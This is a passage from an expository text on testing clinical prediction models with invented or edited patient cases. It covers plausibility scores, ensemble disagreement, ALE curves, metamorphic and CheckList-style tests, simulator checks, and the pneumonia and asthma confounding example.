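| (2, 2) | (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 | 4.2 | 12% |
| (2, −2) | (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 | 80 | practically none |
| (3, 3) | (9 − 16.2 + 9) / 0.19 | 9.5 | 0.9% |

Checking each feature separately can miss an implausible combination. Suppose two features nearly always rise together, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The cases (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally ordinary when each feature is checked alone, but (2, −2) almost never occurs because it pairs a high value with a low one.

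The formula assumes that the data form a single oval cloud. In the dataset of children and geriatric patients, a 45-year-old may be close to the centre and get a D² near zero, although the dataset has no patients near her age. D² can also miss implausible cases when the relationship between two variables is curved. *RealAC* (2025) gives the example of sleep, since both too little and too much can impair cognitive performance. The correlation between sleep and performance may be close to zero, in which case D² would not flag somebody who sleeps three hours a night and performs superbly.

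More flexible scores can handle data that forms clusters or curves. A Gaussian mixture describes the data as several overlapping ovals. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and rates a case as more unusual the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) compared 26 methods on a standard collection of outlier datasets, measuring how often an outlier gets a higher score than an ordinary case. Its new neural model scored 88.3%, a Gaussian mixture 87.9% and a nearest-neighbour method 87.1%, so a tester loses little by choosing a simple method.

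Detectors can do worse on edited records than these averages suggest. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on intensive-care data, concludes that detecting cases far from the training data is more or less solved, but detecting those nearby is not. A record made by changing two values in a real patient's data will often be nearby, and so harder to detect.

### Disagreement among retrained models

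A tester who can retrain the model can do so several times with different random seeds and compare the predictions for the invented case. If the predictions differ widely, the training data did not determine the answer. Retraining takes more compute than calculating a distance score, but it tests more directly whether the data support a particular prediction.

Agreement among models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) trained a group of models on a wavy curve with one input, using training values from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2. The models disagreed strongly at extreme values, but much less in the gap between 0 and 1. Models may therefore agree about a hypothetical patient who falls between two well-represented groups, even if the training data contain no similar patients.

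Models can also agree on absurd inputs. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict deaths in hospital from 588 features of intensive-care patients. They then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and checked whether the models became less certain. Most became more certain, including ordinary groups of retrained networks, so their uncertainty was worse than chance at identifying the corrupted records. Two simple models of the data's density detected the corruption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) likewise recommends using density scores instead of the uncertainty of the predictions.

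*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* describes how networks' outputs drift towards a constant on strange inputs. This drift can make the networks less confident, but a check that looks for disagreement between retrained networks can still miss these inputs, because networks that drift towards the same constant will agree.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) found that disagreement between models was clearly the best sign of unfamiliar data when the models were neural networks, but not always when they were boosted trees. The suggested reason is that an unfamiliar case often ends up in a part of the tree where training outcomes were mixed. Every model then gives an unsure prediction, and those predictions may be similar. With boosted trees, a tester should therefore also look at how unsure each model is.

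Ulmer and colleagues also removed whole groups of patients from the training data, such as those with epilepsy or thyroid disorders, and tested whether the scores would show that these patients were new. Apart from newborns, almost none of the groups stood out, even with the density models. This is the right result for a test of plausibility, since all of them were real patients. But it also means that a good score doesn't guarantee that the model has learned from similar patients.

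### Review by an expert

A doctor can judge whether a patient could exist even if no such patient is in the data. This is the most expensive check, so it is best saved for cases that pass the hard rules but whose scores leave doubt. Mixing in some rare real records, without telling the doctor which ones they are, shows how often the doctor rejects a real patient.

Automatic scores seem to measure something different from what people judge. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 lay people to rate 85 optimised counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for plausibility and four other qualities. The combined rating had a correlation below 0.1 with both the distance to the five nearest records and a score that is high when two different models agree on the case. Raters also agreed poorly with one another, which is a reason to ask more than one expert. Doctors might do better than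 lay people, and the study was too small to detect moderate correlations within a single dataset.

### Linked sliders

A tester can avoid many implausible cases by letting related features move together. The formula for the Mahalanobis distance can be rewritten as

D² = x₁² + (x₂ − ρx₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

The term x₁² measures how unusual the first value is, and the other term measures how badly the second value fits the first. For (2, −2) the terms are 4 and 76, so nearly all of the distance comes from the mismatch between the values. For (3, 3) they are 9 and 0.5, so the case is rare but its values fit together well.

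The same formula shows where a linked slider should go. Among real cases with a given x₁, the second feature has an average of ρx₁ and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If the first slider is at 2 and ρ = 0.9, the second feature averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, with a standard deviation of √0.19 ≈ 0.44. About 95% of such cases have a second value between 0.95 and 2.65. The interface can move the second slider to 1.8, or shade that range and let the user choose.

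Suppose weight averages 80 kg with a standard deviation of 15 kg, and waist averages 95 cm with a standard deviation of 12 cm. If weight were raised to 110 kg, two standard deviations above average, waist would rise to about 117 cm, give or take 5 cm.

If a tester changes a real patient's weight and sets the waist to the average for the new weight, the patient's own difference from the average is lost. The tester can keep that difference instead. Suppose a patient has a standardised weight of 1 and a standardised waist of 0.5, where 0.9 is typical for that weight. The difference is −0.4. At a weight of 2, the typical waist is 1.8, so the tester sets the patient's waist to 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. Restricted shuffling uses the same idea when it exchanges only these differences between records.

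These formulas work only for straight-line relationships. *RealAC* presents a method that also aims to preserve curved ones, without requiring the analyst to draw a causal diagram. A learned generator can fill in many linked values at once.

### Should heart rate follow blood pressure?

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* warns that changing a patient's blood pressure but not their heart rate may give inaccurate results, since the two often rise together. But whether the heart rate should also change depends on the question the test is meant to answer.

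| Question | What to do with the heart rate |
|---|---|
| Does this model use blood pressure? | keep it fixed |
| What does the model predict for a typical patient with a systolic pressure of 160? | move it to a typical value for such patients |
| What does the model predict for this patient after a drug has lowered the pressure? | move it in the way that the drug would |

For the question about the drug, correlations can give the wrong direction for the change in heart rate. Beta blockers lower both blood pressure and heart rate, while some drugs that widen the blood vessels lower blood pressure but raise heart rate. A kidney specialist with 30 years in practice, interviewed for *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, wanted to adjust types and doses of medication on the screen and watch the effect on a patient's blood pressure. A slider that follows correlations can't show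 that effect. Even with the right heart rate, an ordinary risk model may mislead, as it did for Jane.

A correlation works in both directions. If ρ is 0.9, setting x₁ to 2 moves x₂ to 1.8, and setting x₂ to 2 moves x₁ to 1.8. A cause works in only one. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, gives the rule for features that depend linearly on their causes. If the matrix A contains the strength of each causal link, adding δ to feature i changes the whole record by

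(I − A)⁻¹ δeᵢ

where I is the identity matrix and eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Suppose x₁ causes x₂ with a strength of 0.9 and there are no other links. Adding 1 to x₁ then adds 0.9 to x₂, but adding 1 to x₂ leaves x₁ where it was. In the same way, somebody who changes jobs will probably see their salary change, while a pay rise does not give them a new job.

Some interfaces have this kind of link built in. In *Outcome-Explorer* (2021), the user changes one variable and sees the effect on the others and on the outcome. But the causal model also makes the predictions, so the tool doesn't test a separate model already in use. *XplainAct* (Zhang, Hegde and Mueller, 2025) simulates interventions for one individual within a subgroup. Its case studies, on opioid deaths and voting in a presidential election, show what the interface can do but not whether its users draw the right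 conclusions.

Timing also affects whether a case is plausible. *Visual Analytics for Causal Reasoning from Real-World Health Data* (2025) points out that doctors usually want to know what would have happened if a treatment had been given at a particular point, such as after the fever spiked on day 3. A slider can lower a patient's weight and blood pressure instantly, but in a real patient those changes might take months, and other values would change in the meantime.

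### Marking the real value on each curve

The dots that Goldstein and colleagues put on each ICE curve at the record's real value can also expose extrapolation. The researchers showed this with a simulation based on the formula

Y = 10X₁² + 1[X₂ ≥ 0] + noise

where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Both features ranged from −1 to 1, but no case had positive values for both. The other three quadrants each had about a third of the 1,000 cases.

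The researchers fitted a random forest and drew the ICE curves for X₁, with a dot on each curve marking the record's actual X₁ value. Among records with a negative X₂, the dots covered the whole range. Among those with a positive X₂, every dot was to the left of zero, yet the curves continued to the right and rose roughly in proportion to X₁². The forest had no data where both variables were positive, so it must have extrapolated the shape from other parts of the data.

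In this case the guess was about right, since the formula gives 6.4 + 1 = 7.4 at X₁ = 0.8 and a positive X₂. But if the formula had given 100 throughout the empty quadrant, the 1,000 training cases, and therefore the forest, would have been the same.

Their wine example shows the same thing in real data. They trained a small neural network on about 5,000 Portuguese white wines to predict quality ratings from 11 chemical measurements. On average, the predicted rating rose with pH. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted rating fell and then rose again at high pH. The plot had no dots on that rising part, so no low-alcohol wine in the data had such a high pH. Goldstein and colleagues think the network probably learned the rise from the stronger wines.

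The dots also change how to read the diabetes example, in which predicted risk rose steeply with skin-fold thickness for some people. The highest curves belonged mainly to younger people, for whom the predicted effect of a thick skin fold was an extrapolation.

This method works only if the analyst separates the curves by the right second feature. If the dots in the simulation had all been one colour, they would have covered the whole range of X₁, because records with a negative X₂ fill the right-hand side. With 11 features the analyst can try every colouring, but with hundreds this is impractical.

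### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a curve that stays close to the data from the start. The method is called accumulated local effects (ALE) and has four steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about the same number of records.
2. Run the model twice for each record, with the feature at the lower and upper edge of the record's own interval and everything else unchanged.
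3. Average the change in prediction within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its average over the records is zero.

As a formula,

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v. The inner sum runs over the nₖ records in interval k, whose edges are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. As before, cᵢ stands for the other features of record i.

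Here is a made-up example with four patients and a model of diabetes risk.

| Patient | Weight interval | Risk at lower edge | Risk at upper edge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60–80 kg | 10% | 12% | 2 |
| B | 60–80 kg | 14% | 18% | 4 |
| C | 80–100 kg | 20% | 27% | 7 |
| D | 80–100 kg | 25% | 34% | 9 |

The average change is 3 points in the lower interval and 8 in the upper one, so the curve is 0 at 60 kg, 3 at 80 kg and 11 at 100 kg. Apley's centring rule takes the curve's value at the upper edge of each patient's interval, which gives an average of (3 + 3 + 11 + 11)/4 = 7. Subtracting 7 from the curve gives −7, −4 and 4. Partial dependence would also have required a prediction for patient A at 100 kg with a slim person's waist.

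The partial dependence curve shows, for each weight, what the average prediction would be if everybody had that weight and nothing else about them changed. The ALE curve shows how much the prediction changes, on average, when the weight changes a little for people who already weigh about that much. Each step of the ALE curve is calculated from different patients, so the curve from 60 to 100 kg doesn't follow one person gaining weight.

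A simpler way to stay near the data is to average the predictions for all records near each value, but this mixes up the effects of correlated features. Apley's example is Y = X₁ + X₂², with X₁ and X₂ almost equal in every case. Between X₁ = 0.2 and X₁ = 0.8, the average of nearby predictions rises by about 1.2, from 0.24 to 1.44, but only 0.6 of that increase comes from X₁. ALE compares predictions for the same record with only X₁ changed, so X₂² cancels out.

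Apley fitted a decision tree to 200 such cases. ALE was close to the truth, but partial dependence was much too high at low values of X₁ because it used the tree's predictions in a corner of the input space with no data. He then added noise and trained a neural network on each of 50 new datasets. ALE was close to the truth every time, while partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also needs fewer model runs, two per record compared with 50 for partial dependence at 50 values.

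ALE also has difficulties when features interact strongly. If the model is f = x₁x₂ and both features are standardised and bell-shaped with correlation ρ, the partial dependence on x₁ is flat, but the ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, which is U-shaped if ρ is positive. Neither curve describes the model well on its own, because the effect of x₁ depends entirely on x₂. Apley recommends looking at the two features together. ALE's small steps can also break exact relationships between features, such as the one between weight and BMI.

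### Blocking a case or showing a warning

People invent cases partly to cover patients who are rare in the data, but these are the patients a strict filter removes. A cut-off that keeps 99% of real patients rejects 100 people in a dataset of 10,000, and those could include all 20 of the women over 90 with kidney disease.

The rewritten formula for D² partly solves this. If the tester chose an extreme x₁ on purpose, there is no reason to penalise the case for it, and the filter can use only the term that measures how well x₂ fits. The 99% cut-off for that term alone is 6.6, so (3, 3) passes with 0.5 and (2, −2) still fails with 76. This assumes that the features are related in the same way at the extremes, where few records can confirm it.

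Some programs block implausible cases completely. *ACE* does this by giving them an infinite penalty. *P2CE* (2026) also rejects outliers, but its search continues past them because a larger change can make a case plausible again. A slider that stops at the first implausible value would miss such cases. For example, in the dataset of children and geriatric patients, a user who raised a patient's age from 12 could not reach 80.

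Blocking implausible cases makes sense when a program is searching for advice to give a loan applicant, who cannot use a suggestion that nobody could follow. It is less suitable for a tester looking for faults, because an odd case may reveal one.

The most relevant evidence from users concerns plausible explanations in general, and it doesn't favour strict filtering. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), people learning an abstract game did better when they saw the counterfactuals closest to what they had just tried than when they saw ones that a program had restricted to plausible values. One possible reason is that the plausible ones were further from the player's attempt, and so harder to learn from. The players had no outside knowledge of the game, so the result may not carry over to doctors.

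Beretta describes Feature Space Navigator, a slider tool that doesn't block any combination of values and relies on users' common sense to spot implausible ones. The slider colours show the model's score at each value, but not whether the values are plausible together. Beretta acknowledges that users may be confused when the tool presents an absurd case as a success, and suggests adding visual cues or "lightweight warnings" for changes that stray too far from realistic patterns. The tool doesn't have these yet, and its user study is still to come. There seems to be no published test of whether people notice such warnings or act on them.

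For now, the argument for warning about implausible cases instead of blocking them is that a tester can ignore a flagged case but can't examine one that the software refused to create. A sensible default is to block only cases that break a hard rule, and to show the distance score next to the prediction for everything else. Testers should be able to turn off even the hard rules, because they may want to know what the model does with a typing error.

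The tester can also measure how often a filter wrongly rejects plausible cases by running it on real patients with rare characteristics. If it rejects 15 of the 20 women over 90 with kidney disease, it will probably reject most invented patients like them too, so the cut-off is too strict for testing the model on such patients.

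## Judging an answer that has no true label

Even if a fictional patient passes every plausibility check, a tester can't check the model's survival prediction against a real outcome, because there isn't one. Software testers have the same difficulty with any program whose correct output they can't work out in advance. A test oracle is a way of deciding whether an output is correct, and *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) notes that machine learning programs often lack one.

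When the correct output is unknown, a tester can check how several outputs relate to one another. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.2, but sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the program should return the same number for 1.2 and π − 1.2. If the two numbers differ, the program has a fault. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and testing with these rules is called metamorphic testing. Passing the test doesn't prove that the program is correct, since a program that always returned twice the correct sine would also pass.

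Testers have found real bugs in several machine learning tools this way, including Weka, a popular open-source package. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) lists 21 metamorphic relations for such systems and separates properties that must hold from properties that a user only expects. For example, a nearest-neighbour model predicts from the most similar training records, so reordering the training records must not change its predictions, except when there are ties. Any other change means the program has a bug. A user may also expect predicted survival to fall as a cancer gets worse, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this. When a model breaks that expectation, the code may be working as intended, and the problem may lie in the data, the choice of model or the expectation itself.

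### Five substitutes for a label

In this table, f(x) is the prediction for the base case, f(x′) is the prediction for the edited or invented case, and ε is a small tolerance that the tester chooses in advance.

| Substitute | Condition to check | Patient example |
|---|---|---|
| A case with an obvious answer | f(x′) ≥ t, where t is the alarm threshold | A patient whose blood pressure and breathing stay at critical levels for two days should set off the alarm. |
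| A change that should not matter | −ε ≤ f(x′) − f(x) ≤ ε | A glucose reading of 121 instead of 120, well within measurement error, should hardly change the risk. |
| A change that should move the prediction one way | f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε | A higher cancer stage should not raise predicted survival. |
| A physical law or a simulator s | f(x′) − f(x) has the same sign as s(x′) − s(x) | More insulin with the same meal should lower predicted glucose. |
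| Expert opinion | f(x′) lies within the range of the experts' estimates | Three doctors put the risk of death between 0.5 and 0.8, so a prediction of 0.05 needs explaining. |

A tolerance of 0.1 may suit a model whose predictions are spread between 0 and 1, but it is too loose for a rare outcome. If an irrelevant change lowered a patient's predicted risk from 0.12 to 0.03, the model would pass even though its prediction had fallen by three-quarters. For rare outcomes, it is better to set the tolerance in log-odds.

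No single kind of test is enough. A model that gave every patient a risk of 0.13 would pass every test that checks whether the prediction stays the same after an irrelevant change. It would also pass every directional test that only forbids the risk from moving the wrong way. It would fail a test that requires a high risk for a patient who is obviously dying and a low risk for one who is obviously well.

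### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the first three of these ideas into CheckList, a method for testing models that process text. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with obvious answers. An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the prediction, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction in a particular direction. The last two need no labels, so a tester can run them on thousands of unlabelled examples and report the share that fail.

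The researchers tried the method on commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives failure rates for one test of each type.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious case: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and similar sentences | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Invariance: swap one place name for another in a tweet | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
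| Direction: add a phrase such as "You are lame" to a tweet | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

They also tested two research models. One gave the right answer for 91.5% of the held-out sentences that contained a negation, but failed on 84.8% of the invented sentences with a negation at the end. The held-out sentences contained other clues to the right answer, while the invented ones had few clues besides the negation.

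These models are long out of date, but the studies of people who used the method are still useful. A Microsoft team spent about five hours using the method on its own service, which it had already tested extensively, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a second study, 18 people had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing. Those given a list of abilities to test, such as negation and the order of events, wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs. Adding software that generates many sentences from a template raised the averages only to 13.5 tests and 6.2 bugs. These averages are rough because each group had six people, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the list. Someone testing a patient model could write a similar list before inventing any patients, with entries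 such as missing values, changed units and extreme readings.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn against reading too much into a pass. The commercial services correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but this showed only that they were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

Other researchers have since adapted the method to agents that plan their actions (*Beyond Value*, 2022) and to large language models (*Test It Before You Trust It*, 2025).

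### Patients who are obviously ill

*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of obvious cases to intensive care. The researchers started from real patients who had survived with healthy readings, and changed one or more vital signs to critical levels over 48 hours, which gave them 177,507 invented patients. They labelled all but 18 from reference ranges in the medical literature, and two doctors reviewed those 18. The researchers then checked whether models that predict death in hospital raised an alarm.

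| Model | Correct with one abnormal vital sign | Correct with several |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| Neural network | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Larger neural network | 22.4% | 69.3% |

These poor figures depend on labels that are open to question. The researchers labelled a patient whose readings stayed critical as a death, but intensive care staff treat patients with dangerously low temperatures, and many of these patients survive. Only 13.2% of the patients in the original data died. A low predicted risk of death could therefore be accurate for a patient who urgently needs attention. The number of cases also overstates the evidence, since 126,950 of them came from five base records. Pias and colleagues acknowledge that the invented patients differed greatly from the training data and that poor results were to some extent expected. They still consider the failures unacceptable,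 because patients like these could arrive at a hospital.

Comparisons between predictions are more convincing here because they don't depend on the death label. When the researchers raised six vital signs to critical levels at once, the logistic regression predicted a lower risk for every resulting patient than for the healthy patient it was based on, which is hard to justify. The smaller neural network made the same mistake for about a third of them.

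Another comparison used the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores a patient's eye opening, movement and speech. The smaller network gave a patient with scores of 1, 1 and 5 a much better chance of survival than one with scores of 2, 2 and 5, even though higher scores are better. This contradicts a clear expectation, but the first patient is unusual, because they talk normally without opening their eyes or moving in response to anything. The researchers used every possible combination of scores, so a doctor would probably find some of their cases implausible.

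The study also shows how easily a tester can write a bad directional test. Breathing can be dangerously slow or dangerously fast, so a test that expects risk to rise with breathing rate is wrong for half the range. A better rule is that risk should not fall as a reading moves further from normal in either direction. The logistic regression could not satisfy this rule, because for each vital sign it predicted higher risk at one end of the range at most.

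### A simulator as the judge

Sometimes we know from science which way a prediction should move. Insulin lowers blood glucose and carbohydrates raise it, so a model that predicts glucose for someone with type 1 diabetes should respond accordingly. In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) trained two neural networks on six weeks of data from one patient. The only difference was that one network first converted each insulin dose and meal into an estimate of how much was still active in the body. Their typical errors in predicting glucose 30 minutes ahead were almost equal, at 21.4 mg/dL without the conversion and 21.7 with it.

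Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, showed that insulin raised the plain network's glucose predictions. The patient usually injected insulin at meals, in doses roughly proportional to the carbohydrates, so the network had learned the joint effect of eating and injecting. This hardly affected its accuracy, because meals and injections came together in the held-out days too.

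The fault became important when the researchers used the networks to choose extra doses of insulin. If glucose was above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal, a program tried various doses i and picked the one with the lowest cost:

cost = (predicted glucose − 120)² + 10i²

With the plain network, a larger dose raised the predicted glucose, which increased both terms, so the program never recommended insulin. With the other network, the program usually recommended one extra injection.

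Nobody could know what those injections would have done to the real patient, so the researchers used a simulator. It fits equations for the body's handling of glucose and insulin to the patient's own data, then recalculates the glucose curve with other doses. The median share of time in the healthy range rose from 60.9% to 80.7% with the better network's advice and stayed at 60.9% with the plain network's. These results come from five meals of one patient, and a simulator is itself a model that can be wrong about the size of an effect. It is much more reliable about the direction, which was enough to reject the plain network. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* recommended that studies report why a model predicted low blood sugar as well as whether it was right.

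### Survival and cancer stage

Most diseases have no simulator, so doctors have to supply the expected directions. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* followed this approach from start to finish with the records of 85,432 American men who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer. The task was to predict from 23 features whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% were. A boosted-tree model trained on 68,345 of the men reached an AUROC of 0.77 on the rest.

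The researchers then drew a partial dependence curve for tumour stage, which has ten possible values. Doctors would expect survival to fall or stay level at each step, but the curve went up as well as down. So did the curves for PSA, a protein measured in the blood, and for one of the grades that describe how abnormal the cancer cells look. These irregularities appeared where there were plenty of patients as well as where there were few, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. A neural network trained for the same task also went against doctors' expectations for tumour stage, but its curve had a different shape, as one might expect from an underspecified problem.

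The team surveyed five clinicians, asking how an increase in each feature would affect a patient's chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. Where most agreed on the direction of the effect, the researchers discussed the feature further with their main clinical collaborator. They ended up with nine features for which an increase should never raise predicted survival: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, PSA and two grades of the cancer cells.

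They then trained a second model with these nine directions as constraints. For each constrained feature j, the training software guarantees that

f(x with a higher value of feature j) ≤ f(x)

for every possible patient x. This is stricter than the original check, which looked only at average curves and could miss individual ones that rise.

The constrained model also had an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples of each size. The constraints improved accuracy with 100 or 200 patients and made no visible difference with more. To check whether the model was so flexible that any constraint would be harmless, the researchers reversed all nine directions, so that predicted survival could never fall with age or stage. Accuracy was significantly worse with the reversed constraints at every size, so the records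 supported the doctors' view.

Some of the irregularities may not have been faults in the model. The overall stage group, the tumour stage and how far the cancer has spread were separate features, but doctors work out the group largely from the other two. Changing the tumour stage while the group stays fixed can therefore produce a contradictory record, just as changing weight without BMI does. Going from T1b to T1c is also not obviously a change for the worse, because T1a and T1b describe tumours found by chance in tissue removed for another reason, while T1c describes tumours found by needle biopsy.

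### Whether clinicians could tell the models apart

The same team ran a randomised experiment to test whether clinicians who saw only how the models handled individual patients would prefer the constrained one. Six clinicians judged 36 patients each, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw one bar chart of Shapley values from each model, showing the five features that mattered most and whether each raised or lowered predicted survival. The team randomised the order of the charts and did not tell the clinicians how the models differed. The models were trained on only 400 patients, and the team chose pairs that behaved very differently.

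The clinicians picked the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident whichever model they picked. The paper gives more weight to the finding that they chose the constrained model more often when the two models' Shapley values for a patient were further apart. Each extra unit of distance raised the odds by about 34% (p = 0.031). But since the overall rate was below half, the clinicians must have leaned slightly towards the unconstrained model when the distance was small. Each patient went to only one clinician, so the study can't show whether two clinicians would have agreed.

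The result is less surprising because each chart covered only one patient. A model breaks a directional expectation when its prediction for one patient is inconsistent with its prediction for another, which a single chart can't show. The survey asked the doctors for general rules, which a computer could then check across thousands of patients. That seems a much better use of their time for finding this kind of fault than asking them to judge predictions one at a time.

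### The asthma patients

Doctors' expectations can also conflict with the records even when both are correct. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

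A directional test would have flagged this rule, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But in the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

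The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and it knew several ways to correct that. But it worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for instance about pregnant women. It chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in a form that anyone could see and change.

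Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients, using a model that adds up one curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846, and the researchers could inspect every curve. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it.

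In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) argued that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. The asthma pattern is right for a health insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but the model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. He advised keeping the suspicious features during training and editing their curves afterwards. Without an asthma column, a model could presumably learn much of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing, where it would be harder to find.

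Held-out accuracy can't settle a conflict like this. In the prostate study, reversing the doctors' directions made the model less accurate, which was good evidence that the doctors were right. With the pneumonia records, the same check would count against them. A model forced to treat asthma as dangerous would do worse on held-out patients with asthma, because they had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Few patients with asthma went without that care, so the size of the corrected risk has to come from medical knowledge or other data.

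### Moving a slider and treating a patient

The made-up numbers in this table show how the asthma pattern can arise.

| Patients | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths with intensive care | Share who got intensive care | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 12% | 5% | 10% | 11.3% |
| With asthma | 20% | 8% | 90% | 9.2% |

Patients with asthma die more often under either kind of care. They die less often in the records because most of them got the better kind:

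0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 8% = 9.2%

A model that has asthma as a feature but not the type of care will learn the figures in the last column. When a tester moves the asthma slider from "no" to "yes", the predicted risk drops from 11.3% to 9.2%. This drop correctly describes two groups of patients who received different care. But a doctor deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home needs to compare 8% with 20%, and the model has no slider that would show that difference.

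Adding the type of care as a feature would solve the problem in this table, where nothing else matters. In real records, doctors also choose intensive care because a patient looks very ill, and they don't record everything they see. A model might then learn that intensive care raises the risk of death, much as an ordinary model made blood-pressure drugs look harmful for the fictional patient Jane.

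An experiment avoids this because the researchers decide who gets which treatment, usually at random, so the choice has nothing to do with how ill a patient is. Writing T for the treatment that a patient received and Y(a) for the outcome under treatment a, random assignment means that

E[Y | T = a, X = x] = E[Y(a) | X = x]

A prediction model estimates the left side, while a doctor wants to know the right side. Goldstein and colleagues used depression data from a clinical trial, so they could interpret their model's prediction after switching a patient from therapy to the drug as an estimate of how that patient might have responded to the drug.

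Even with random assignment, a model's predictions can be read causally only if the model is accurate. This one was trained on only 156 people. It explained about 40% of the variation in their scores, but would probably do worse on new patients because that figure comes from the same people it was trained on. Each treatment must also have been given to people similar to the patient in question; otherwise, the prediction is extrapolation. The glucose data did not meet this requirement because the patient rarely took extra insulin without eating.

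The other features should date from before the treatment began. Suppose the model had included how well people slept in the eighth week. If the drug relieves depression partly by improving sleep, switching the treatment while holding sleep fixed would leave out part of the drug's effect. The drug would also look better than it was if people who did badly on it left the trial and the analysis ignored them.

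A trial also supports causal conclusions only about the feature that the researchers assigned, which here was the treatment, not marital status. The model's prediction that married people would do better with therapy may help a doctor choose between the two treatments. But it doesn't mean that getting married would make therapy work better, since married people may also differ from unmarried people in age, income and much else. And the predicted difference for one patient is an average over people with the same recorded features, so two patients with identical records could still respond in opposite ways.

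Without an experiment, the equation holds only under the further assumption that the features include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The records can't prove this, because some influences may not have been recorded. A tester has to ask the people who chose the treatments what information they used, and then check whether the model receives it.

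## Generating test sets for rare groups and changed populations

An expectation test can show that a model is wrong about a patient even when nobody knows the patient's outcome, but it can't show how often the model is wrong. Estimating an error rate requires many labeled cases, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. A hundred fictional women over 90 would give a misleading error rate for that group if the tester had described half of them as critically ill.

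The calculation is the same as with real data. For a model f, a test set D and a group S,

A(f; D, S) = (1/n) Σ M(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n cases in D that belong to S, and M scores each prediction, for example as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A generator can supply as many pairs of x and y as the tester wants, so the difficulty is making sure the labels are right.

### Where the cases and labels come from

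| Source | How it makes a case | Where the label comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator learned from data | imitates patterns in real records | the generator produces it with the features, or the tester requests it | the learned link between features and outcome may be wrong for a rare group |
| Rule-based simulator | follows rules that experts wrote | the disease or outcome that the rules gave the patient | real records are messier than the rules |
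| Physical simulator or rendered scene | solves equations or draws a three-dimensional model | the settings that the tester chose | the simulation leaves out part of the real variation |
| Edited real image | adds a known change to a recorded image | the label of the original image | the edit may change the right answer |

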